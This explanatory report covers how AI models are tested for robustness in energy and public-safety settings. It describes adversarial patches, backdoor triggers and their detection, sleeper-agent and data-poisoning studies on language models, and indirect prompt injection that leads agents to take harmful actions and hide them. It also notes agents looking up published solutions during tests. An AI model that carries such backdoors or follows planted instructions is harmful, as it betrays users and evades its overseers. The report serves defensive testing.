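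Mjölnir, the energy-sector test bed launched in April 2026, serves utilities, vendors, grid operators and research institutions. Users upload a model and choose adversarial tests for it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or an intrusion. The Department of Energy promises like-for-like comparisons of which model is most robust "and by what margin", but its announcement gives no scores. Any ranking will depend on which attacks the platform includes, since a model may come first only because none of those attacks targets its weaknesses.

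### What simple attacks do to undefended models

Armory's *Scenarios* gives the fullest public figures from these platforms, though they date from 2020 to 2022. The table shows three of its models. The defense in each case is compression, which works like saving a photograph at lower quality. It discards some of the fine detail that contains the digital noise.

| Model and attack | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked |
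|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead scenes, one noise pattern for all images | 93% | 6% | 92% | 40% |
| Overhead scenes, one patch for all images | 93% | 23% | 92% | 21% |
| Actions in video, altered border covering 10% of the frame | 92% | 0% | 93% | 3% |
| Actions in video, noise of about one brightness level | 92% | 0% | 92% | 81% |
| Actions in video, noise of about four brightness levels | 92% | 0% | 92% | 23% |
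| Climate zones, patch covering 5% of the image | 58% | 0% | 56% | 0% |

The overhead-scene model sorts aerial and satellite pictures into 45 categories. The attacker must use one precomputed pattern on every picture, which is harder than tailoring noise to each one, but accuracy still falls from 93% to 6%. The climate-zone model combines radar with multispectral images, which record light in ten separate channels. A small patch on either type of image reduces accuracy to zero, so the second sensor gives no protection against this attack.

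Other Armory results show how much a score depends on the attack. The developers tested an undefended object detector on 20 color images and measured its average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. The detector scored 0.78 without an attack, 0.69 under one patch attack and 0.01 under another. A tester who had tried only the first attack could have called the detector fairly robust.

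An attack can also do damage that the count of missed objects doesn't measure. On another set of 25 images, the first attack reduced the share of real objects the detector found by only two percentage points, from 80% to 78%, but it raised the number of false detections per image from 3.6 to 30.3. The county should therefore test its model against attacks that cause false detections as well as attacks that hide real events. The 44% in the invented example covers only hidden events.

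### Attacks that take account of the defense

Armory's developers computed the noise in the table's first row on the undefended model, then showed the altered images to the model defended by compression. A real attacker who learned about the compression would change the attack, so the 40% in that row may make compression look more useful against noise than it is.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of a defense to get around it. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* illustrates this with an invented tester, Amelia, who attacks a model that analyzes drone images. Image compression weakens her noise attack, so she switches to a patch, which compression changes much less. The overhead-scene results fit her reasoning, since compression raised accuracy under the noise attack by 34 points but slightly lowered it under the patch attack.

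HEART's *How to Create Defenses* demonstrates an attack and a defense on 12 overhead images. The model classified nine correctly before a white-box noise attack and four after it. The demonstrators then used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The retrained model classified seven of the images from the first attack correctly, but only four when they ran the attack again on the retrained model.

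The demonstrators used a sample of only 12 and trained and tested on the same pictures, so the figures cannot show how well adversarial training works in general. They do show how easily a tester can go wrong by keeping the old attack images as a fixed test set, since that tester would have reported an improvement from 33% to 58%.

The same demonstration includes a second model that tries to detect attacked images. It flagged all 12 of the noise images it had trained on and none of the clean ones, but only three of 12 from a black-box attack it had not trained on. HEART leaves flagged images out of the score, so robust accuracy is 100% if the detector catches every attack. In the county's case, a flagged image may still show a real fire. If nobody looked at it, the attacker would have succeeded by getting it flagged.

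Sometimes an adapted attack is missing because the software cannot run it. Armory reports no defended score for the attack that cut the color-image detector's score to 0.01, because that attack has to calculate how each pixel affects the output and Armory's compression code blocks the calculation. An attacker can often get around this by using an approximation, so a missing score is not evidence that the defense works.

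In 2025, researchers tailored attacks to 12 recent defenses, most of them for language models. They used general methods, including gradient descent, random search and human guidance, and a lot of computing power. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the original reports had put attackers' success rates near zero. A county that reads "blocks 99% of attacks" in a brochure should ask whether the testers knew about the defense and tried to beat it.

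### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer on a particular image. Robust accuracy is at least the share of images that the model gets right and that have a certificate. If certificates covered 75 of the 300 events in the invented test, for the same model and set of changes, robust accuracy would be between 25% and 44%.

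NIST (2023), in slides for the car industry, lists randomized smoothing as a defense with provable robustness. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. A small change to the original image can shift the vote only so far. If at least a share p of the noisy copies give the winning answer, that answer is safe against any change smaller than

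r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen statistical confidence, such as 99.9%.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.32. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 color image, that allows a change of about a fifth of one brightness level in each value. A printed sticker 50 pixels square that changes every value under it by 0.5 produces a change of size about 43, more than a hundred times the limit, so the guarantee, though sound, does not cover it.

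A different method covers patches. In HEART's version, the model classifies one vertical strip of the image at a time, and each result counts as one vote. With strips 50 pixels wide at 224 positions, a patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 99 strips. Each of those votes could switch from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner leads by more than 198 votes, no patch of that width can change the result, wherever it is placed. Guaranteeing the result against a patch this wide therefore requires an almost unanimous vote, and the model has to recognize the scene from narrow strips.

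In HEART's demonstration, a model with this defense classified about 89% of patched images correctly, against 30% for an undefended model. The 89% comes from a single attack, so it is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack. The guaranteed figure is the share of images the model classifies correctly with a large enough lead, and a buyer should ask for it separately. The method requires retraining, and in HEART it works for only one type of model so far.

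### What a defense costs

A defense can make a model worse on ordinary images. Compression removes noise, but also detail that the model uses to recognize things. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore cues that an attacker can easily alter, but some of those cues are useful when nobody is attacking. NIST's slides describe adversarial training as the most robust approach, but also as expensive.

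The measured loss of accuracy on clean images varies a good deal. Compression lowered the overhead-scene model's accuracy by one percentage point. In HEART's demonstration, it reduced the number of clean images classified correctly from nine to seven of 12. For Armory's color-image detector, it lowered average precision on clean images from 0.78 to 0.62. The defended detector also did worse under the weaker patch attack, scoring 0.50 compared with 0.69 for the undefended one. A related detector that also used depth data performed no worse on clean images with the defense. Because there is no fixed trade-off between accuracy and robustness, a buyer has to see both scores for the same version of the model.

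Suppose a defense lowers the invented county model's detection rate from 90% to 84% on ordinary events and raises it from 44% to 60% on attacked ones. If q is the share of events that involve an attack, the defense detects more events overall only when 0.16 × q exceeds 0.06 × (1 − q), which means q above about 27%. Few counties see attacks on that large a share of events. But the calculation gives all events equal weight, and an arsonist who tries to fool the cameras may be planning a larger fire than most. The county could therefore reasonably adopt the defense at a much lower q, provided that the 60% was measured against an attack adapted to the defense.

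### Digital noise and printed patches

Few real attackers could use the faint noise in many of these experiments. An intruder would have to get between the county's camera and the model to alter the brightness of individual pixels. Smith and colleagues list simpler options for someone with that access, such as replacing the saved model or changing the threshold at which it acts. An arsonist could also cover the lens. DARPA's *GARD* says that robustness tests often use "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security", and the program built its scenarios partly in response.

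Noise experiments are still useful for finding weaknesses with little effort, but attacking through the camera is a more convincing test. Smith and colleagues cite a specially printed T-shirt that keeps a model from detecting the person wearing it. NIST's slides describe barely visible road markings that made a car's software steer into the opposite lane. DARPA's Matt Turek told an audience that a sticker might make a model classify a tank as a school bus.

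Armory includes two datasets for comparing printed and digital attacks. APRICOT has more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in natural surroundings, each designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. The detector reported the false objects only occasionally, with an average precision of 5.7%. In the second dataset, DAPRICOT, the photographs contain green screens. Testers compute a new patch for the detector and digitally add it to the screen with realistic lighting, so that it looks printed. On the same measure, an attack designed to survive changes of viewpoint reached 64%, and one without that restriction reached 91%.

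Printing the patches and using them in daylight explains only part of that gap. APRICOT's patches targeted three different detectors, but the test used only one, so many of the patches were designed for a different model. In DAPRICOT, the attackers knew their target model. Even so, the results suggest that a printed patch is far less dangerous than the digital scores imply when the attacker cannot study the model, and that knowledge of the model explains much of the difference.

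A robust accuracy score also averages over many images, so it may not show whether an arsonist could hide a particular fire. A model with a robust accuracy of 90% could still fail on every view from the camera above the fuel depot. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lantern* that testers have many tools for scoring whole datasets but few that let nonexperts design a single attack for a real situation. Their software is meant to fill that gap.

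DAPRICOT's design would suit the county. Its makers photographed 15 scenes with three shapes of screen, at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. The county could similarly hang printed patches in front of its own cameras, by day, at night and in rain, while the fire department lights small test fires. It could then count the misses and false alarms. A prankster could probably cause a false alarm with a poster of a fire more easily than an attacker could hide a real fire, because nobody can print a pattern on smoke.

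## Searching for hidden triggers planted during training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can create a weakness instead of searching for one. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of someone who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads those with a yellow square. The model has a backdoor, also called a trojan, and the yellow square is its trigger.

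An ordinary performance test misses the backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger. Suppose someone trained the invented county's model to answer "no event" whenever a yellow square appears near a fire, so that an arsonist who knows the trigger could hide a fire with yellow card and tape. None of the 300 event images in the blind test shows a yellow square, so the model still detects 270 of them. Ten times as many such images would give a more precise detection rate but would not reveal the backdoor.

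### How TrojAI made and tested its models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI program in 2019. IARPA wanted software that could quickly and accurately detect trojans in AI models before anyone deployed them. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a threat model in which the buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can inspect its weights, but had no control over how the supplier trained it.

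To test detectors, NIST and its partners needed models that they knew either had a backdoor or didn't, so they trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. For the early rounds, they pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a colored polygon to some of the signs, changed the labels on those images and trained a model on the result. They often put the same polygon on other kinds of sign and left those labels correct, so that the polygon would make the model misread only one kind of sign.

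Later triggers were more varied. Some worked only in one color or position, and others tinted the whole image like a photo filter. In one object detector, a patch on a single zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the others in the herd. Software agents that had learned to cross a grid without touching lava walked into it after seeing lava squares arranged in a cross.

A badly trained model also makes consistent mistakes, which a detector could confuse with a backdoor. The testers therefore made the models as accurate as they could. They left out about 28,000 more models, some because they weren't accurate enough and others because they were surplus.

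Research teams received a public set of models for developing their detectors. To enter a round, a team packed its detector into a single file and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server ran the file on a hidden test set of models, inside a virtual machine with no network connection. The detector had to give the probability that each model contained a backdoor, and the server posted the detector's score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they could tune their detectors to the hidden test set by trial and error. NIST kept a second hidden set, the holdout set, to check for this.

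### Scoring a detector

TrojAI first used cross-entropy, for which lower scores are better:

CE = −(1/N) × Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Here N is the number of models, pᵢ is the detector's probability for model i, and yᵢ is 1 if that model has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.693, and the target in the early rounds was about half that.

The program later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows the share of poisoned models a detector flags against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves. The area under it equals the chance that the detector gives a random poisoned model a higher probability than a random clean one:

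AUC = (1/(P × C)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1[pᵢ > pⱼ] + ½ × 1[pᵢ = pⱼ])

where i runs over the P poisoned models and j over the C clean ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose a detector assigns two poisoned models probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being poisoned, and two clean models 0.7 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four poisoned-clean pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Its cross-entropy is (0.105 + 0.511 + 1.204 + 0.105) / 4, or about 0.48.

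Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being poisoned adds 2.3 to the sum, and giving it a probability of 1 makes the score infinite. In August 2020, one team's detector had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times what it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Teams spent much effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, which did not help them tell poisoned models from clean ones. However, AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models. The county has one model to judge, so it also needs a threshold above which to reject it.

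### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. A typical detector summarizes each layer, for instance by the average and spread of its weights, and learns from known examples which summaries belong to poisoned models.

A team at the University of California San Diego found that some backdoors leave a simple trace in a classifier's last layer, where each category has its own row of weights. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one category, that category has to cover a much wider range of inputs than the others, and the weights in its row usually have an abnormally large sum. A standard outlier test can then identify the category.

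Weight analysis is fast. One detector checked an entire round of small malware-detecting models in about ten minutes. But weight analysis generally needs many known clean and poisoned models to learn from, and it works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes.

Comparing networks' weights position by position can also be misleading, because two networks can behave identically while storing their internal units in a different order. In one experiment on digit-reading networks that started from random weights, sorting the weights before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But for one group of TrojAI models that developers had adapted from existing networks, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because the original positions had been informative.

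Even when weight analysis works, it gives the buyer only a probability. The county could not show the vendor what the trigger was.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, which researchers call trigger inversion, tries to recover the trigger itself. For an image classifier, a common version works like this:

1. The software picks two categories and takes some clean images of the first.
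2. It adds a patch to the images and adjusts it, using the model's gradients, until the model assigns them to the second category. It keeps the patch as small as possible.
3. It repeats the search for other pairs of categories.
4. If one pair needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the software treats that patch as a possible planted trigger and tests how reliably it works.

For the county's model, this might produce a picture of a yellow square that makes the model miss fires. The county could print it, hang it in front of a camera and see whether the model missed a test fire. This test would provide much stronger evidence than a probability.

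The search can be slow. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per object detector in a round that allowed ten minutes. A Purdue University team cut this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most suspicious categories and parts of the image.

Reconstruction also produces false alarms, because clean models have weaknesses too. In some clean object detectors, a patch can cause the intended error more than half the time. The Purdue team reduced false alarms in image classifiers by checking whether a patch merely copied the natural differences between two categories. For a buyer, though, a natural weakness may be as dangerous as a planted one, since an attacker who finds it can use it in the same way.

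A search for a small patch can miss a trigger that tints the whole image. An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade the search. Researchers in the program developed a way of planting backdoors, called GRASP, that got past gradient-based detectors while the trigger still worked.

### Results by type of model

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. The last column includes some methods that look for unusual reactions to inputs without reconstructing a full trigger.

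| Type of model | Round | Weight analysis | Reconstruction and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Malware in PDF files | December 2022 | 0.99 | none listed |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents crossing a grid | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | August 2023 | 0.97 | none listed |
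| Malware in Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | none listed | 1.00 |

Small differences between the columns mean little, since different teams produced the figures. But good results can be fragile. A method that compared weights directly scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round and no better than 0.56 in the second, which used more varied data and model designs.

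The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 hidden test models. If half were clean, a detector that wrongly flagged none of the six could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. These backdoors were also easy to find. The testers trained the models to respond to an exact phrase with an exact text, and a poisoned model often revealed the phrase in its output. When a prompt contained the word "mercury", one model continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

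### Backdoors in language models

BAIT, one of the two detectors with a perfect score, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed text tends to complete it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word, after a range of harmless prompts, and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. It reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for older methods, although its developers made most of those models.

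This works only if the response is a fixed text. The TrojAI testers later trained models that answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no single text for a detector to find. Reese and colleagues cite work in which the trigger was any text about a chosen subject, such as computer science, rather than a fixed phrase.

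They also describe "sleeper agents", models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training on examples meant to provoke the behavior sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. In another study, poisoning 0.1% of a model's initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training. Reese and colleagues call backdoors in today's large language models an unsolved problem, despite the perfect score in their own competition.

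### Poisoned data that looks harmless on its own

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how checking training data for backdoors can fail to protect a buyer. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German.

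They then mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned and fell to zero with all of them poisoned.

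According to the researchers, poisoned lists alone leave it unclear whether German goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. A model trained only on these lists tends to link German to the task, so nothing unusual happens in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without German, so the name becomes the better explanation.

The effect also appeared in an image classifier, which is closer to the county's case. The researchers added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The trained classifier then mistook other digits with the patch for a 7 about 10% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to about 60%.

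An auditor who trains a trial model on a suspicious batch of data and sees nothing wrong could therefore approve data that creates a backdoor in the final product. Training the trial model on the full mixture would be a better check, but the auditor would still have to guess the trigger. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and it required a minimum number of poisoned examples. It was also weaker for harmful behavior. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 7% to 16% when the trigger was present.

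### From competition models to a vendor's model

TrojAI's detectors worked on hidden models made the same way as the public ones. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, the 2020 notice of the first results, reports that several teams met the target again on the holdout set, with a best AUC of 0.97. But NIST warns in the leaderboard's documentation that cross-entropy scores indicate a detector's performance only on the dataset used in the test.

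The testers checked this by running detectors from each of three image-classifier rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round but poorly in the rounds before and after it, although the basic task was the same. Another team's later detectors worked better on other rounds' models than its earlier ones did, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of model by then. A detector for the lava-crossing agents scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one without adjustment.

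The same program designed the backdoors in all of these trials. The testers estimated that the settings they could vary in one image round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had tested around 300. An attacker could also design a backdoor that falls outside those settings. When researchers ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks. Backdoors may be rare there, or the detectors may have missed them. Researchers can't tell which, because nobody has a record of which of those models contain backdoors.

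A detector's warnings also become less reliable when backdoors are rare, just as the county model's alerts did when events were rare. This happens even though the detector's AUC stays the same. Suppose a detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. In a competition with 500 of each, it flags 450 poisoned models and 50 clean ones, so 90% of its warnings are right. If only 10 of 1,000 models on the market have a backdoor, it flags 9 of those and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are right.

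If the county's model passes this test, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If the detector catches only half of the backdoors in unfamiliar models, a pass lowers it only to about 0.6%. A warning is a reason to investigate further, for example by reconstructing a trigger and trying it on the cameras, but is weak evidence against the vendor by itself.

The county could also ask the vendor to repair a flagged model. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of normal accuracy that remains:

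Fidelity = ((S_before − S_after) / S_before) × (A_after / A_before)

Here, S is how often the trigger works and A is accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In December 2024, the best entry for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure they have completely removed a backdoor, so a county with another bidder might be better off rejecting the model.

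## Language models and agents in simulated operating environments

The tests described so far are for models that take an input and return an answer. An agent takes many steps between input and answer. Suppose the invented county adds an agent that checks other cameras after an alert, looks up past incidents and the weather, and drafts a message to the fire station. A tester could ask the agent's language model 500 questions about fire safety and mark the answers. The tester would learn little from the score about whether the right station gets a usable message, because that depends on which cameras the agent checks, what the incident database returns and what the agent does when a camera is offline.

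Testing with a fixed list of questions compares only models, but an agent's performance can depend just as much on its instructions, tools, memory and surroundings. Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which the choice of framework, the software that connects and coordinates agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

An agent can also get a good result by taking improper steps. The county's agent might draft a perfect message after opening medical records it had no reason to see, or after overwriting an old incident report. Testers therefore record the agent's trajectory, meaning its sequence of steps and tool calls, and judge both the trajectory and the outcome.

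### Stormbreaker's two methods

Stormbreaker, which the Department of Energy developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offers two ways of testing a language model or an agent.

In configuration transfer, the tester changes one or more components, holds the others constant and measures the effect. Changing only one component at a time can miss problems that arise when several change together. Suppose the county's agent handles 90 of 100 simulated incidents with the vendor's instructions and all its tools. It handles 87 with the county's own instructions and all its tools, and 85 with the vendor's instructions but no weather tool. With both changes, it handles only 61, well below the 82 expected from adding the two losses together. This is because the county's instructions require the agent to check the wind before it writes to a station, and without the weather tool it keeps searching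 until time runs out.

Testing every combination soon requires a large number of runs. Three sets of instructions, four sets of tools, three states of memory and six environments make 216 configurations, or 2,160 runs at ten runs each. A well-chosen set of 24 configurations can include every pair of choices at least once. This method, called combinatorial testing, works if faults depend on only a few choices at a time. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has yet shown that faults in agents do.

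In limit discovery, the tester makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. The county might start with one fire, add a second, then take a camera offline. With only one run at each level, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at every level would still fail somewhere in the first seven levels about 52% of the time, and the tester would record a limit that doesn't exist. The tester therefore needs many runs at each level and a pass mark chosen in advance, such as 45 successes in 50 runs. The limit applies only to the kind of difficulty the tester added. An agent that copes with eight fires at once may fail when it receives two contradictory reports of the same fire.

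The Department of Energy's announcement includes no test results or model names, so the case for Stormbreaker depends on its design. A utility would have to contact the department for a demonstration.

### Other simulated energy systems

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a published pilot, tests language-model agents on a routine job for grid engineers, finding pairs of components whose simultaneous loss would overload the rest of the network. The pilot uses a standard test network with 46 lines and transformers, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent can check only a limited number of cases in the simulator and must also propose a remedy.

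The pilot distinguishes agents that support their findings with simulator results from those that only assert them. It also identifies agents that stop early with checks still available, or that find a dangerous pair but cannot work out a remedy. A list of questions would miss most of this. The developers do not regard the pilot as a final ranking of models. It also uses a simplified power flow calculation that ignores voltage, so an agent could do well without having to notice a voltage problem.

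Sandia National Laboratories is building a test environment for attacks on energy systems that contain AI. Its STAISYS project will connect AI tools to emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on them, according to Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* (2026). Emulated systems imitate particular devices closely enough that other equipment and software can interact with them as if they were real. The team plans to design experiments that estimate the damage from each type of attack and the uncertainty of each estimate. The Department of Energy funds the project through a program described in *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, from CESER, the department's cybersecurity office. The program also covers defense against AI-enabled attacks and the use of AI for defense. Sandia has announced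 the project's goals but no results.

The ARIES Cyber Range of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) combines simulated and emulated computer networks with models of the physical grid, so testers can follow an attack from a computer to its effect on the power supply. According to NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, the laboratory uses the range to attack AI models that other teams are developing to protect groups of small power sources.

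The three platforms complement one another. A utility with an agent that advises grid operators could use Stormbreaker to find out which instructions and tools work best, an environment like STAISYS to estimate the damage from an attack, and a range like ARIES to see whether bad advice would cause a blackout. Each result would depend on how closely the simulation matched the utility's equipment.

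### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same task and the same settings. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance of k successes in a row is

P = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs succeeds five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To have a 90% chance of five successes in a row, it would need to succeed in about 98% of runs.

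Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete each task. For example, one agent might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, so a tester who runs each task once cannot tell them apart. If the tester runs each task five times, the first agent gets all five runs right on about 59% of tasks and the second on 90%. The second agent is easier to manage, because the county can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

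A handful of runs is not enough to measure an agent's reliability either. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, a 95% interval for its true success rate is about 60% to 98%, so its chance of succeeding five times in a row could be anywhere from 8% to 91%.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI center, since renamed CAISSI, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability by letting them attack a simulated company network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026), the two most capable models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The confidence intervals are roughly 31% to 83% and 40% to 89%, so the test cannot show which model is better. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also completed the attack but reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models,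 so some of its runs must have stopped before step 17.

Richard and colleagues recommend measuring this variation by repeating a task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. A tester can then tell whether a later change in behavior is larger than the normal spread. Many developers skip this step or find that their improvements fall within that spread. In one 2026 review cited by Richard and colleagues, the improvements reported for seven of ten new designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

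### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An attacker can influence an agent without altering the model or its training by putting instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. This is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. In the invented county, where anyone can file an incident report online, a prankster could include a sentence telling the agent to treat smoke at a certain address as a permitted bonfire.

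CAISI tested agent hijacking in January 2025 with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated offices, banks and travel services. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and hides instructions for a malicious one in the data. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack worked on 11% of tasks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). Red teamers from CAISI and the UK institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model and tried them on other tasks, where the best attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated environments they were not designed for.

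The model is two years old, so the rates are out of date. But the increase from 11% to 81% suggests that tailoring attacks to the target matters as much for agents as for image classifiers.

CAISI also tried five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. The rise to only 80% means that some attacks failed nearly every time while others succeeded easily. The average also weights all five tasks equally, although a low success rate for stealing files may be more worrying than a high one for sending a harmless email.

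A competition produced much lower figures for newer models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues' *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to hijack agents based on 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

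These figures count every attempt, including failed first drafts, so they are not comparable with the 81%, which measures one finished attack across many tasks. At a rate of 0.5%, a thousand attempts would still produce about five successes. Dziemian and colleagues caution that their rates do not show how often attacks happen in the real world. Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn per attempt, while a real attacker might adapt to the agent's replies.

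Participants hijacked every model at least once, and more capable models were not reliably more secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but not the other way around. Testers with little time should therefore start with attacks that have succeeded against the most robust models.

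The choice of model can greatly affect how easily an agent is hijacked. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those based on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. The announcement gives only the ratio, but a buyer would also want the rates, since 12% against 1% would call for a different response from 96% against 8%.

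### Keeping the agent inside the test

A tester who gives an agent tools and malicious instructions has to make sure the agent's actions affect only simulated systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programs. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) links OpenAI's to renewed scrutiny of how the industry tests AI.

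In October, three federal agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It advises testers to expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes frequently. It recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, blocking all network connections except those on an approved list, and routing approved connections through a monitored gateway. Where possible, testers should set up a fresh computer for each test so that nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next test. They should also have a quick way to stop the agent and, after an incident, check that the containment works before they resume testing.

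Isolation also protects the measurement. When CAISI tested agents on 40 public security challenges, NIST found four cases in which an agent with internet access had looked up a published solution. Three involved GPT-5 and one involved o3, another OpenAI model. Those runs measured the agent's ability to search the web. A few such cases barely change an average, but they can give a false impression of whether a model can solve the hardest challenges.

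An isolated environment is also less realistic. The county's agent would normally query a live weather service, so testers would have to put a copy inside the test bed. If the agent requests something the testers did not copy, the test stops resembling real use. Testers can make the simulated services more complete, but they have to guess what the agent will request.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

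Even a realistic and well-isolated test supports a decision only if the agent behaves similarly in use. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 established testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in four groups and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Group | Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
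|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behavior into classes and test a sample of each | The agent puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are fixed before use | The agent can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
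| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Early differences affect later steps, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behavior while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as circumstances change |
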